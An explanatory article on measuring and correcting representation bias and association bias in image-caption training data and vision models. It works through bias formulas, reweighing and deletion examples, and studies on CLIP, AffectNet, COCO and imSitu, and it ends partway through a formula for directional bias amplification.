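# Representation bias and association bias in multimodal training data

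## The two kinds of bias and how each is measured

A collection of images and captions can give a skewed picture of groups of people in two ways. Representation bias concerns how often a group appears. Association bias concerns what the group appears with, such as an occupation, an object or a word. For example, a photo collection may contain too few women, or it may contain plenty of women but show most of them as nurses. A collection can have either bias without the other.

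The difference matters because developers use such collections to train systems that label, search for and generate pictures. One common remedy is data balancing, in which developers delete, repeat or reweight training examples until chosen statistics reach target values. Its effect depends on which statistics they choose. A group's share of the data is a first-order statistic, an average of a single variable. The association between a group and an occupation is a second-order statistic, because it describes how two variables vary together. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as perceived gender, age group or race/ethnicity, is called the sensitive attribute.

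### Captioned images and CLIP

Most of the data comes from the public web, where pictures often come with alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the image. Dataset builders save each picture and its alt-text as one training example. LAION-400M holds 400 million such pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited the full dataset. The dataset's builders filtered out duplicates, low-quality entries and pairs whose text had little to do with the image, but none of these filters concerns who appears in the pictures.

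CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a widely used method of learning from image-text pairs, and the resulting model has the same name. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), using 400 million pairs they had collected. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. This cap roughly evens out the topics, but the mix of people within each topic still reflects what is on the web.

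The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. Each training batch of N image-caption pairs (32,768 in the original) has N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the real pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N wrong pairs do not. This objective does not separate occupation words from gender cues. If captions containing "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, signs that a picture shows a woman help match it with its caption, and training strengthens the link between those signs and the word.

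A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user chooses any set of labels and puts each into a phrase such as "A photo of a nurse". The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the similarities between the picture and the phrases are rescaled into probabilities that add up to one. If the only labels are "man" and "woman", even a photograph of a teapot therefore gets a split between them. This split is useful for measuring a model's defaults.

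### Bias in the data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, a study from Google DeepMind, define each bias twice, once for a dataset and once for a model. For the dataset, let s_k equal 1 if an example shows group k and 0 if it does not. The average E[s_k] is then the group's share of the data. Let π_k be the share that someone has chosen as the target for that group. Data representation bias is the largest gap between target and share over all the groups:

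Data RB = max over k of |π_k − E[s_k]|

If 1,000 photographs each show one person, 200 of them women and 800 men, and the target is one half for each gender, the gap is 0.3 for both, so the representation bias is 0.3. The score depends on the choice of target. Against a target of 20% women and 80% men, the same photographs have no representation bias. The targets need not add up to one, because groups may overlap (a woman also belongs to an age group) and many pictures show nobody. In one check of their balancing method, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set the target π to 12% for each perceived gender and 1% for each age group.

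For association bias, let y_r equal 1 if label r, say "nurse", applies to an example, and 0 otherwise. E[y_r | s_k = 1] is the share of examples with group k that carry the label, and E[y_r | s_k = 0] is the share among examples without the group. Data association bias is the largest difference between the two, over all groups and labels:

Data AB = max over k and r of |E[y_r | s_k = 1] − E[y_r | s_k = 0]|

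If 60 of the 200 women and 40 of the 800 men are nurses, the rates are 30% and 5%. The association bias is then 0.25, provided no other label has a wider gap. This formula has no π, so using it assumes that the right difference is zero.

Because the formula subtracts shares, the gap is small for rare labels even when the ratio between groups is large. If 0.9% of the women and 0.1% of the men are welders, the ratio is nine to one but the gap is 0.008. The condition s_k = 0 also covers every example without the group, including images with no people. Of the roughly 376 million LAION-400M pairs that Girrbach and colleagues could still download, only about 108 million images contained a person large enough to label. In a dataset like that, an occupation will appear more often in pictures with women than in pictures without them, even if men and women hold it at identical rates. Comparing women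 directly with men avoids this problem.

Instead, audits often report the share of women among the nurses, which is 60 of 100 in the example. That number is easy to understand, but it mixes the two biases because it depends partly on how many women are in the collection.

Association bias extends an older criterion, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), under which a decision must be positive equally often in every group. For example, a bank that approves 40% of the men who apply should approve 40% of the women. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) allow a small difference between groups. A predictor satisfies ε statistical parity if its highest group average exceeds its lowest by at most ε. If we treat a dataset's labels as the decisions, and two groups divide the data between them, the association bias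 for a label is the smallest ε that meets this condition. Comparing examples with and without each group attribute extends the idea to groups that overlap.

There is also a convenient link to covariance, the quantity E[s·y] − E[s]·E[y]. Write p for the group's share of the data, a for the share of the group's examples that carry the label, and b for the share among the rest. Then E[s·y] = pa and E[y] = pa + (1 − p)b, so

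covariance = pa − p(pa + (1 − p)b) = p(1 − p)(a − b)

As long as the data contains examples both with and without the group, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when a = b. The label is then equally likely with and without the group, which means the two yes-or-no variables are independent. Zero covariance does not guarantee independence for variables in general. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y is x², their covariance is zero although x determines y. It does guarantee independence for variables that only take the values 0 and 1, as Alabdulmohsin and Lucic note, so a balancing algorithm can remove an association by reducing the covariance to zero. Covariance is a poor substitute for association bias as a score, though, because it also depends on how common the group is. In the example with rates of 30% and 5%, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, and it would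 shrink further if women became rarer, even with those rates unchanged.

### Bias in the model

For a trained model, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues put the model's outputs where the data's values stood. Let f_k(x) be the probability that the model assigns to group k for image x, and f_r(x) the probability that it assigns to label r. Then

Model RB = max over k of |π_k − E[f_k(x)]|

Model AB = max over k and r of |E[f_r(x) | s_k = 1] − E[f_r(x) | s_k = 0]|

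If CLIP's only label options are "man" and "woman", and it gives "man" an average probability of 0.6 across pictures of household objects, its representation bias is 0.1 relative to an even target of 0.5. If it gives "nurse" an average probability of 0.35 on pictures of women and 0.15 on pictures of men, its association bias for that label is the difference, 0.2.

The meaning of a model's representation bias depends heavily on the test images. On the 1,000 photographs above, a classifier that recognised every person correctly would score 0.3, which would reflect the photographs rather than a default preference in the model. The measure isolates a default preference only when the images hold no evidence about gender. For such images, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which says that two options should get the same probability when there is no evidence for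 either. They therefore test CLIP on 8,000 random images from ImageNet, a benchmark of mostly objects and animals, and report the average of p(man) − p(woman). With only those two labels and an even target, the absolute value of that average is twice the representation bias.

The test for association bias uses three datasets annotated for perceived gender. FairFace and UTKFace contain faces, and MIAP contains everyday scenes, filtered to images showing a single perceived gender. For each occupation, CLIP is given two labels, the occupation's name and an empty text. The probability it assigns to the occupation is averaged separately for images of perceived men and perceived women. The reported bias is the absolute difference between these two averages, averaged across occupations. This compares women directly with men, which is an improvement on comparing "with" and "without". But the definition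 takes the label with the largest difference, while the test reports a mean, so small differences for many occupations can hide a large difference for one.

Researchers compute data bias on the training set and model bias on separate test images, so the definitions don't imply a fixed relationship between the two values. A model can show a weaker association than its training data, or a stronger one, which the literature calls bias amplification. Researchers therefore need experiments to determine how much of a bias passes from data to model.

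The same set of answers can also show both defaults and associations. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, 60 per occupation, and discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the rest to four vision-language models, which take an image and reply in text. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked only to describe the scene. When told to guess "male or female", all four called the hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of the pictures, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. All four called the construction workers male every time, and three of the four called most of the nurses female.

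The results look like a strong lean towards "male" combined with an association between occupation and gender, which shifts the guesses from one occupation to the next. If the models only reproduced the association, they would label the hairdressers female, and if they only had a default, they would give the same answer for nurses as for construction workers. The percentages are at best a rough guide to the size of the lean, because one-word answers exaggerate it. A model that gives "male" a probability of 55% and always prints the likelier word will answer "male" every time.

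### Where the labels come from

Every formula except the one for model representation bias requires knowing s, and the one for data association bias also requires knowing y. Web pages don't provide either in usable form, so researchers infer them, and each method of inference affects the result in its own way.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues run a classifier on the images and search the captions for keywords, since each source can provide labels that the other lacks. For a picture captioned "female judge sentencing", the caption provides both the gender and the profession, while the image signals are incomplete. For an archery photograph whose caption mentions no person, only the image classifier provides a perceived gender. The researchers keep the two sets of labels separate because merging them can change the measured bias, as they show with an artificial example of eight images. According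 to the image labels, the occupation appears in two of the four pictures with the group and none of the four without it, an association bias of 0.5. If an attribute instead counts as present when either the image or the caption indicates it, the occupation appears in two of the four pictures with the group and two of the four without it, so the association bias for the same eight pictures is zero.

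Automatic labelling is the only practical option for a dataset as large as LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues had three multimodal models label a sample of cropped images of people as female, male, mixed or unclear. They trained a classifier on 100,000 crops, mostly ones that all three models had labelled the same way, and ran it on nearly 200 million detected people. It correctly labelled 97.2% of held-out crops from the same selection, but this probably overstates its accuracy, since the three models agree more often on easy cases. On FACET, a separate dataset with human labels, accuracy was 90%, though the researchers suspect that errors in those labels explain part of the difference. They also compared the classifier's labels for 648 images with those of two human annotators. The classifier never confused male with female, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the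 person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear".

Race/ethnicity is much harder to label. Agreement between the classifier and the humans, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.638. The two humans agreed with each other at only 0.654, so a better classifier would have little room to improve on this.

Human annotators also guess gender from context. *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for auditing image datasets, examines COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by crowdworkers. It reports that 77% of COCO images with a person whose gender is unlikely to be identifiable have a male label.

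The effect of labelling errors on the measurements depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes weaken an association. If a labeller picks the wrong gender 10% of the time in a collection that is half women, a true gap of 0.25 between women and men shows up as 0.20. Guesses from context strengthen an association. When a labeller sees nurse's scrubs on a person whose gender is not visible and marks that person as a woman, the count of female nurses rises, and part of the measured association bias comes from the labeller. Labellers who write "man" when in doubt distort the group shares, and therefore the measure of representation bias. Mistakes can also be more common for one group than another. In *Auditing ImageNet* (2019), the gender classifier used for annotation averaged 69% accuracy on darker-skinned women, so a count based on it would record almost a third of them as men. Newer classifiers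 are far more accurate, but an overall accuracy figure still does not show which groups are mislabelled most often.

Labels of "perceived" gender would record appearance even if the labeller made none of these mistakes. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark of gender bias, states that its makers had no contact with the people in the images, cannot know their pronouns and make no claim about their identity. In MIAP, which Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, annotators choose between predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine and unknown. The paper reserves gender identity for cases where people can report it themselves. Captions also record how the writer saw the person, as Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, and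 they rarely include non-binary labels. These methods can therefore barely measure a dataset's representation bias for non-binary people, whatever target someone picks.

### Representational harm and unequal error rates

In work on video benchmarks such as *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025), "representation bias" means that one kind of input feature, such as a single frame, is enough to do well on a dataset. This sense has nothing to do with groups of people. The term is more often confused with representational harm, which affects a group's standing in society through what people believe about it. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) contrast this with allocational harm, where a group unfairly loses access to opportunities or resources such as jobs or loans. They identify four types of representational harm in systems that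 tag images: treating social groups as natural and fixed, stereotyping them, demeaning them and erasing them.

Katzman and colleagues show that bias measures do not correspond one to one with harms, so we cannot simply treat representation bias as a measure of erasure and association bias as a measure of stereotyping. A tagging system that fails to apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs erases Muslims, no matter how many Muslims are in the training data. A system that tags men with professions and women with their looks perpetuates a stereotype even if every tag is correct. The obvious fix, forcing tags to have the same distribution across groups, can hide the role that group membership plays in people's lives, which Katzman and colleagues count as a form of erasure. Neither bias score is enough to determine whether a given gap does harm.

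A model has unequal error rates when it is right more often for one group than for another. It can have unequal error rates without association bias, or the reverse. In a test set of 100 women and 100 men, with 30 nurses in each group, a model might label as nurses the 30 men who are nurses and 30 women who are not. Its association bias would be zero because it labelled 30% of each group as nurses, but it would have missed every female nurse. Conversely, a model that labelled all 1,000 photographs in the earlier example correctly would have equal error rates and an association bias of 0.25, because 30% of the women in those photographs are nurses, compared with 5% of the men.

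## Correcting one bias at a time: a worked example and a controlled experiment

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, each showing one person, has 700 men, of whom 280 are engineers, and 300 women, of whom 30 are engineers. Men make up 70% of the collection and the target for each gender is 50%, so the representation bias is 0.20. The label "engineer" applies to 40% of the men and 10% of the women, so the association bias is 0.30.

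### Balancing the groups

A developer who corrects the group shares first can weight the photographs so that each gender counts as 500 photographs. Each photograph of a man then gets a weight of 5/7, and each photograph of a woman gets 5/3.

| | Engineers | Others | Total | Share who are engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, original | 280 | 420 | 700 | 40% |
| Women, original | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
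| Men, weighted | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| Women, weighted | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |

The representation bias is now zero and the association bias is still 0.30. The same thing happens with any other numbers. Suppose a group has n photographs, m of which carry the label, and each photograph of the group gets the weight u. The weighted share of the group that carries the label is

um / un = m / n

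so u cancels. The photographs outside the group have a weight of their own, v, which cancels in the same way. Association bias is the difference between these two shares, and no choice of u and v can change it. Repeating photographs works like weighting them. Deleting photographs at random within a group also leaves the shares where they were on average, although in a small group they can drift by chance.

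The proof requires every photograph outside the group to have the same weight, a condition that easily fails in web data. If the collection also includes 1,000 landscapes with nobody in them, engineers appear in 10% of the pictures with women and 16.5% of the pictures without women (280 of 1,700). If the developer again weights the men down to 500 but leaves the landscapes alone, the second figure drops to 13.3% and the gap shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.3. The rates for men and women have not changed. The gap shrank only because landscapes now make up more of the comparison set, which is another reason to compare women directly with men.

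### The verdict depends on the measure

Balancing the groups raised women's share of the engineers from 9.7% (30 of 310) to 20% (50 of 250). A search of the collection for engineers will return about twice the proportion of women, and an audit that reports women's share of each occupation will record an improvement. Other common measures give different results for the same two tables.

| Measure | Original | After balancing the groups |
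|---|---|---|
| Association bias | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 6 |
| Covariance | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Cramér's V | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Cole's coefficient | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Women's share of engineers | 9.7% | 20% |

Covariance goes up because its factor p(1 − p), where p is a group's share of the data, is largest when the two groups are the same size. A developer who checked the correction with covariance would conclude that balancing had made the association worse.

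Cramér's V also rises. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, it is the absolute covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) classifies an association as medium if V is below 0.3 and strong if V is between 0.3 and 0.5. To three decimals, V rises here from 0.297 to 0.346, so the correction turns a medium association into a strong one without changing the rate of engineers in either group.

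Cole's coefficient moves the other way. It divides the covariance by the largest covariance that the group and label totals allow. In this example, its size is the shortfall of women engineers as a share of the number expected if gender and occupation were independent. The original collection has 30 women engineers where independence would give 93 (30% of 310), a shortfall of 68%. The balanced collection has 50 where independence would give 125, a shortfall of 60%.

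The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. A man's odds of being an engineer are 280 to 420 and a woman's are 30 to 270, so the men's odds are six times the women's. Weighting photographs by group alone changes neither the odds ratio nor the association bias. Weighting them by label alone also leaves the odds ratio unchanged, but it can change the association bias. If the developer used every engineer's photograph twice, 57% of the men's photographs and 18% of the women's would show engineers. The association bias would rise to 0.39, while the odds ratio would stay at 6. *Marginal Models* (2023), an overview of statistical models for such tables, points out that this property lets researchers compare odds ratios from tables with different totals. However, the odds ratio fails when even one cell is empty. If the collection had no women engineers, the odds ratio would be infinite, regardless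 of how many would be expected under independence.

Published advice differs on which measure to use. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar compared 17 measures on 20 collections of face photographs labelled with emotions. The measures of overall association between a group attribute and the labels ranked the collections almost identically (the rank correlations were all 0.91 or higher). They recommend Cramér's V because its range and thresholds are easy to interpret. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, advise against it for yes-or-no variables. They use figures from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, when 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Cramér's V for that table is 0.23, which suggests a weak association, while Cole's coefficient is 0.83. V understates such associations because it can reach 1 only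 if the two events coincide exactly. In the engineer example, V would be 0.41 even if none of the 300 women were engineers.

The objection seems right for this purpose. As the table above shows, agreement about which of 20 existing datasets is the most biased does not imply agreement about whether a correction has worked. The safest measures for judging a change in group shares are association bias and the odds ratio, because such a change cannot alter them by itself.

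Finding the particular group-label pairs behind an association involves a similar choice. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) favours normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares on a logarithmic scale how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur under independence. This measure proved useful on Open Images, a photo collection with a very large set of labels. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar prefer Ducher's Z, which has the same formula as Cole's coefficient. One of their collections has no people over 70 among the disgusted faces and very few among the fearful ones. Normalized pointwise mutual information is −1 for the first pair and −0.22 for the second, which makes them look quite different, whereas Z is −1 and −0.9.

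### Removing the association

The developer could have started with the association instead. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing, which the fairness toolkit AIF360 includes. It gives each example with group s and label y the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Men make up 70% of the collection and engineers 31%, so male engineers would make up 21.7% of it under independence. They make up 28%, so each gets a weight of 21.7/28 = 0.775.

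| | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, engineers | 280 | 0.775 | 217 |
| Men, others | 420 | 1.15 | 483 |
| Women, engineers | 30 | 3.1 | 93 |
| Women, others | 270 | 0.767 | 207 |

Engineers are now 31% of the men and 31% of the women, so the association bias is zero. The representation bias is still 0.20, because each group's weighted counts add up to its old total (summing P(s)P(y) over all labels gives P(s)). Women are 30% of the engineers, the same as their share of the collection.

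Kamiran and Calders had decisions about people in mind, such as hiring and lending. Their example has ten job applicants, five of each gender, with four men and two women accepted. An accepted woman gets a weight of 1.5 and a rejected man a weight of 2. They measure discrimination as the difference between acceptance rates, which is the same quantity as association bias for two groups. They chose this measure because its meaning is clear, but they grant that one could argue for a ratio or an entropy-based measure. For learning methods that cannot use weights, they repeat and delete examples until the four cells reach the sizes that weighting would give them.

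They also propose changing labels, which they call massaging. In the photo collection, 63 male engineers would lose the engineer label and 63 women without it would gain it, which would produce the four totals in the table. Massaging can make sense if the labels record past hiring decisions that were unfair, but for photographs it would put 126 false labels into the data.

Completely removing an association from the training data did not always remove it from the model's predictions. In census data where the share of high earners was 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women, a decision tree trained on the unaltered data predicted high income with a gap of 16.48 points. Dropping the sex column did not reduce the gap (16.65 points), since other columns contain the same information. After a version of resampling that repeats and removes borderline cases first, the tree's gap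 was 3.32 points. The same resampling reduced a nearest-neighbour classifier's gap from 17.93 points to 0.11. The effect of the correction on predictions therefore depended on the learning method, even for a table with a dozen or so columns.

### Correcting both at once

To correct both biases, the developer can replace P(s) in the numerator with the target share π(s). With a target of one half, each gender has a weighted total of 155 engineers and 345 others. The data contain only 30 women engineers, so each of their photographs gets a weight of more than five. The weighting corrects the statistics, but the model still trains on only those 30 women and may learn peculiarities of their photographs.

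This works because women make up half of the engineers and half of everyone else. If a group's share is π for every value of a label, its share of the whole collection is an average of those shares and so also equals π, which makes the representation bias zero. Knowing the label also doesn't change the probability of the group, so the two are independent and the association bias is zero.

The argument extends to several labels if the share is π within every combination of them, for example among engineers photographed outdoors and among engineers photographed indoors. Balancing each label separately is a weaker condition, because women could be half of the engineers and half of the people outdoors while every woman engineer is indoors and every male engineer is outdoors. But balancing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no labels already have 1,024 combinations, and weighting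 cannot bring the share of women to one half in a combination that has none. Groups can combine in the same way. A collection may be half women and half Black without containing any Black women, an example of what *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a study of a much larger successor to LAION-400M, calls intersectional bias.

The makers of some laboratory collections remove the association by photographing each participant with every expression, so that a group's share is the same for every emotion. JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, has the greatest possible gender representation bias but no association between gender and emotion. Across their 20 collections, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar found that photographs from internet searches tended to have a more even mix of people than laboratory photographs, but stronger associations.

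### Deleting photographs instead of weighting them

Deletion avoids giving a few photographs enormous weights, but it costs data, and the cost depends on what the developer is trying to correct.

| Correction by deletion | Photographs left | Women | Engineers | RB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 310 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Equal groups, men deleted at random | 600 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 0.30 |
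| No association, most photographs kept | 775 | 75 | 310 | 0.40 | 0 |
| No association, all women kept | 767 | 300 | 77 | 0.11 | about 0 |
| Both | 600 | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

To remove the association while keeping as many photographs as possible, the developer keeps all 700 men and all 30 women engineers and deletes 225 of the other 270 women. The share of engineers among the women rises to 40%, the same as among the men. But only 75 of the remaining 775 people are women, so the representation bias doubles from 0.20 to about 0.40. An automatic procedure that only minimizes the number of deleted photographs would produce the same solution.

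Deleting 233 of the 280 male engineers instead lowers the men's rate to about 10%, the same as the women's. This leaves 767 photographs, only eight fewer than the previous solution, and reduces the representation bias to about 0.11. But it also removes three quarters of the engineers, which matters if the model is supposed to recognise engineers.

Correcting both biases means removing 400 photographs of men, the same number as equalising the groups alone. If the developer picks them at random, 120 male engineers remain and the association bias persists. If the developer instead removes 250 male engineers and 150 other men, each group has 30 engineers and 270 others, and both biases are zero. As before, the drawback is that fewer engineers remain in the dataset, 60 instead of 150.

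### Face photographs with one bias at a time

The arithmetic concerns only the data. To find out what each bias does to a model, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, built training sets that contained one bias at a time. They call association bias "stereotypical bias". They used AffectNet, a collection of face photographs found through internet searches, each with one of seven labels (angry, disgust, fear, happy, neutral, sad or surprise). The photographs have no captions, and the model is an ordinary image classifier, ResNet50, so the experiment resembles CLIP training but is simpler.

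AffectNet itself has almost no gender representation bias, but it does have an association bias between gender and facial expression, which a check of the overall gender split would miss. A classifier for perceived gender labelled 50.5% of its 282,853 training photographs as women, but 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones.

The researchers first deleted photographs until each emotion had as many women as men, which left 117,375 of each gender. They then drew training sets half the size of this pool, all with the same number of photographs per emotion. For representation bias, they gave all seven emotions the same share of women and varied it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. For association bias, they varied the share of women in one emotion and kept the other six at 50%. They drew and trained on each of the 88 resulting sets three times, and tested every model on the same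 3,488 photographs. They measured recall, the proportion of faces with a given emotion that the model labels correctly, separately for women and men.

To measure representation bias, they used the effective number of groups, a diversity measure from ecology. It is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p runs over the group shares. It equals 1 for a single group, 2 for two groups of equal size, and 1.84 for the 700 men and 300 women above. The formula doesn't include π, so its built-in target is equal shares. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar recommend it for representation bias, together with an evenness index that ignores missing groups. A dataset with equal numbers from three out of seven racial groups is perfectly even by that index but has only three effective groups.

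In the sets with representation bias, the effective number of groups ranged from two to one, the full range of this measure, and Cramér's V was zero. In the sets with association bias, V reached at most 0.56, when all the happy faces belonged to one gender. Changing the gender balance within a single emotion also shifted the overall gender split. Women made up 27% of the photographs when all the happy faces were men's, because happy is by far the largest class, and 47% when all the angry faces were men's.

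Representation bias had a surprisingly small effect. When the training data contained no women, women's recall was on average 0.06 below men's, and when it contained no men, women's recall was on average 0.07 above. The largest gap was 0.24, for angry women when the model had trained only on men. Association bias had a much larger effect. With no women among the angry faces, women's recall for that emotion was 0.44 below men's, and with no men among them it was 0.47 above. For neutral faces, the gaps reached 0.69 and 0.76. Nearly all of the difference came from lower recall for the missing group, while recall for the other group rose little.

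In two versions of the training data, all 6,962 angry faces are male. The versions differ only in the other six emotions, where one has no women and the other has about 55,000. Adding those women made the model worse at recognising anger in women, with a gap of 0.44 instead of 0.24.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues explain this by whether gender helps the model predict emotion. If the training data contain no women, gender is no help in telling emotions apart, and what the model learns about angry men carries over to women fairly well. If the data contain thousands of women, none of them angry, being a woman becomes a useful clue that the label is not "angry". The experiment did not test this mechanism directly, but the explanation fits another result. Recall for women rose slightly on the other emotions as it fell on the skewed one, as one would expect if the model had shifted its predictions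 for women from the skewed label to the others.

The association bias score alone is a poor predictor of how much recall for women falls. When all the angry faces are men's, "angry" applies to 11% of the men's photographs and none of the women's, an association bias of 0.11. When all the happy faces are men's, the score is 0.63. Yet recall for women fell by roughly 0.4 in both cases. Recall for angry women declined steadily as their share fell, whereas recall for happy women collapsed only when there were almost none in the training set. Smiles are easy to recognise, and one tenth of the happy class is still more than 5,000 women, compared with about 700 for the angry class.

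In further experiments, published with *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, the researchers skewed the gender balance of the happy and angry faces at the same time. When both emotions lacked the same gender, the model overused the other five labels for that gender, even though the training data for those labels was balanced. Skewing the two emotions in opposite directions did not have this effect, although it gave a higher Cramér's V, so a single score for the whole dataset does not capture the difference.

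A follow-up study, *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025), added race and seven measures of model bias. Association bias again had the stronger effect. However, the researchers warn that the available measures may be better at detecting the effects of association bias, so they could have missed some of the harm from leaving groups out. The original experiment has a similar limitation, because it measured unequal error rates but did not test the models for a default preference.

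The follow-up also shows that deletion can remove far more data when there are more groups to balance. Balancing gender within each emotion kept 83% of AffectNet's training photographs. For race, the researchers had to drop two of the seven groups because they had too few photographs. Balancing the remaining five left 14,910 photographs in each group, about 26% of the original total. Within each emotion, every group had to be cut to the size of the smallest. There were only 680 angry East Asian faces, so only 680 of the 16,982 angry white faces could stay.

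Group shares may matter more in other tasks than they did in these experiments. Every model started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains people of both genders, so even the models then trained only on men may already have learned some features of women's faces. Men and women also express most emotions in similar ways, which makes it easy to generalise from one gender to the other. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues note that earlier studies of age and of commercial gender classifiers found larger effects of under-representation, and they expect the balance between the two biases to vary by task.

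## COCO and imSitu: what remains after labels and gender are balanced

Every face photograph in AffectNet has a single emotion label, so researchers can balance gender against everything the labels record. Everyday scenes are harder to balance because a photograph of a woman in a kitchen may also contain a child, a microwave and a wine glass, and the labels may cover only some of them. Since 2017, researchers have used two collections of such photographs, COCO and imSitu, to test whether models still learn gender associations after the labels are balanced by gender.

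COCO's labels show which of 80 types of object appear in each photograph. About 79% of the photographs contain more than one type, and every photograph has five captions. imSitu has about 125,000 images from the web. Each image is labelled with one activity, such as cooking or jumping, and with the people and things that play a role in it, including the agent who performs it.

Neither COCO nor imSitu has a separate gender label. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) took perceived gender from the agent's noun in imSitu and from the captions in COCO. They discarded COCO photographs whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. They also dropped activities that people do not usually perform, such as wagging, and objects that seldom appear with people. This left 212 activities and 66 objects.

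### Models that exaggerate the gender ratio

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether trained models amplify the associations in their training data. For each activity or object, they calculated

men's share = images with the label and a man / images with the label and a man or a woman

In imSitu's training set, men were the agents in 33% of the cooking images. A model that predicted the activity and the agent together identified the agent as a man in only 16% of the images it labelled as cooking. For "serving", men's share of the agents fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the model's predictions. For "tuning", it rose from 88% to 100%.

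The summary measure is the average change, across labels, in the majority gender's share of a label's images from the training data to the predictions. On the test images, the average was 0.042 for imSitu and 0.040 for COCO, or about four percentage points. Labels that were already heavily skewed tended to shift further.

One cause of amplification is that classifiers usually give only the most probable answer, which exaggerates an imbalance, as it did in the one-word guesses about gender. A model that drew its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would keep the shares in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) make this argument in *Data Feedback Loops*, using nurses and doctors as an example. They also simulated feeding predictions back into the training data, with 16 rounds of retraining on imSitu. Each round added 5,000 images, of which the model had labelled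 either 50% or 80%. For activities in which women made up about 70% of the agents, the first model predicted women 90% of the time, and the last did so 95% or 97% of the time, depending on the share of model-labelled images. For activities with more men than women, predictions shifted further towards men.

To reduce this amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the predictions rather than the training data. They required men's share of each activity, counted over the whole test set, to stay within five percentage points of its value in the training data. Their algorithm first labels every image separately. If too many of the predicted cooks are women, it lowers the score for the combination of "woman" and "cooking" and labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%. The average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 on imSitu and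 from 0.040 to 0.021 on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The method needs a whole batch of test images, because a single prediction has no gender ratio. It also aims for the ratio in the training data, so it can only undo what the model added to the association. Even if it had worked perfectly, two thirds of the predicted cooks would have been women.

### A threshold change that removed the average effect

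Men's share of a label depends partly on how many men are in the collection, as women's share of the engineers did in the worked example. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, show how this distorts the 2017 measure. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men are in 56% of the oven photographs, so the measure classifies ovens as associated with men. But the paper's figures imply that ovens appear in about 1.4% of the men's photographs and 2.8% of the women's. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, men's share of the oven photographs fell by ten points, so the measure recorded negative amplification.

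The excess of men also affected the predictions. The model predicted a man in 75.6% of the COCO images, although only 71.2% showed one. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for answering "man" until the model predicted men about as often as they appeared. The measured amplification dropped from 0.040 to 0.001, a much larger improvement than the 0.021 that the constraints had achieved.

The average effect on COCO therefore came mostly from a general lean towards "man", which is closer to representation bias in a model than to association bias. Some objects may still show amplification, because increases for some objects and decreases for others can cancel out in the new average.

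The 2017 measure also leaves the direction of the effect unclear. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have wrongly predicted keyboards in photographs of men, or wrongly predicted men in photographs with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the photographs of men, below the true rate of 0.32%. But it predicted a man in 78% of the photographs that contained a keyboard, above the true share of 70%. The problem was in the gender predictions, so correcting the object detector would not have solved it.

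They propose measuring the two directions separately:

Gender to label: P(predicted label | true gender) − P(label | true gender)

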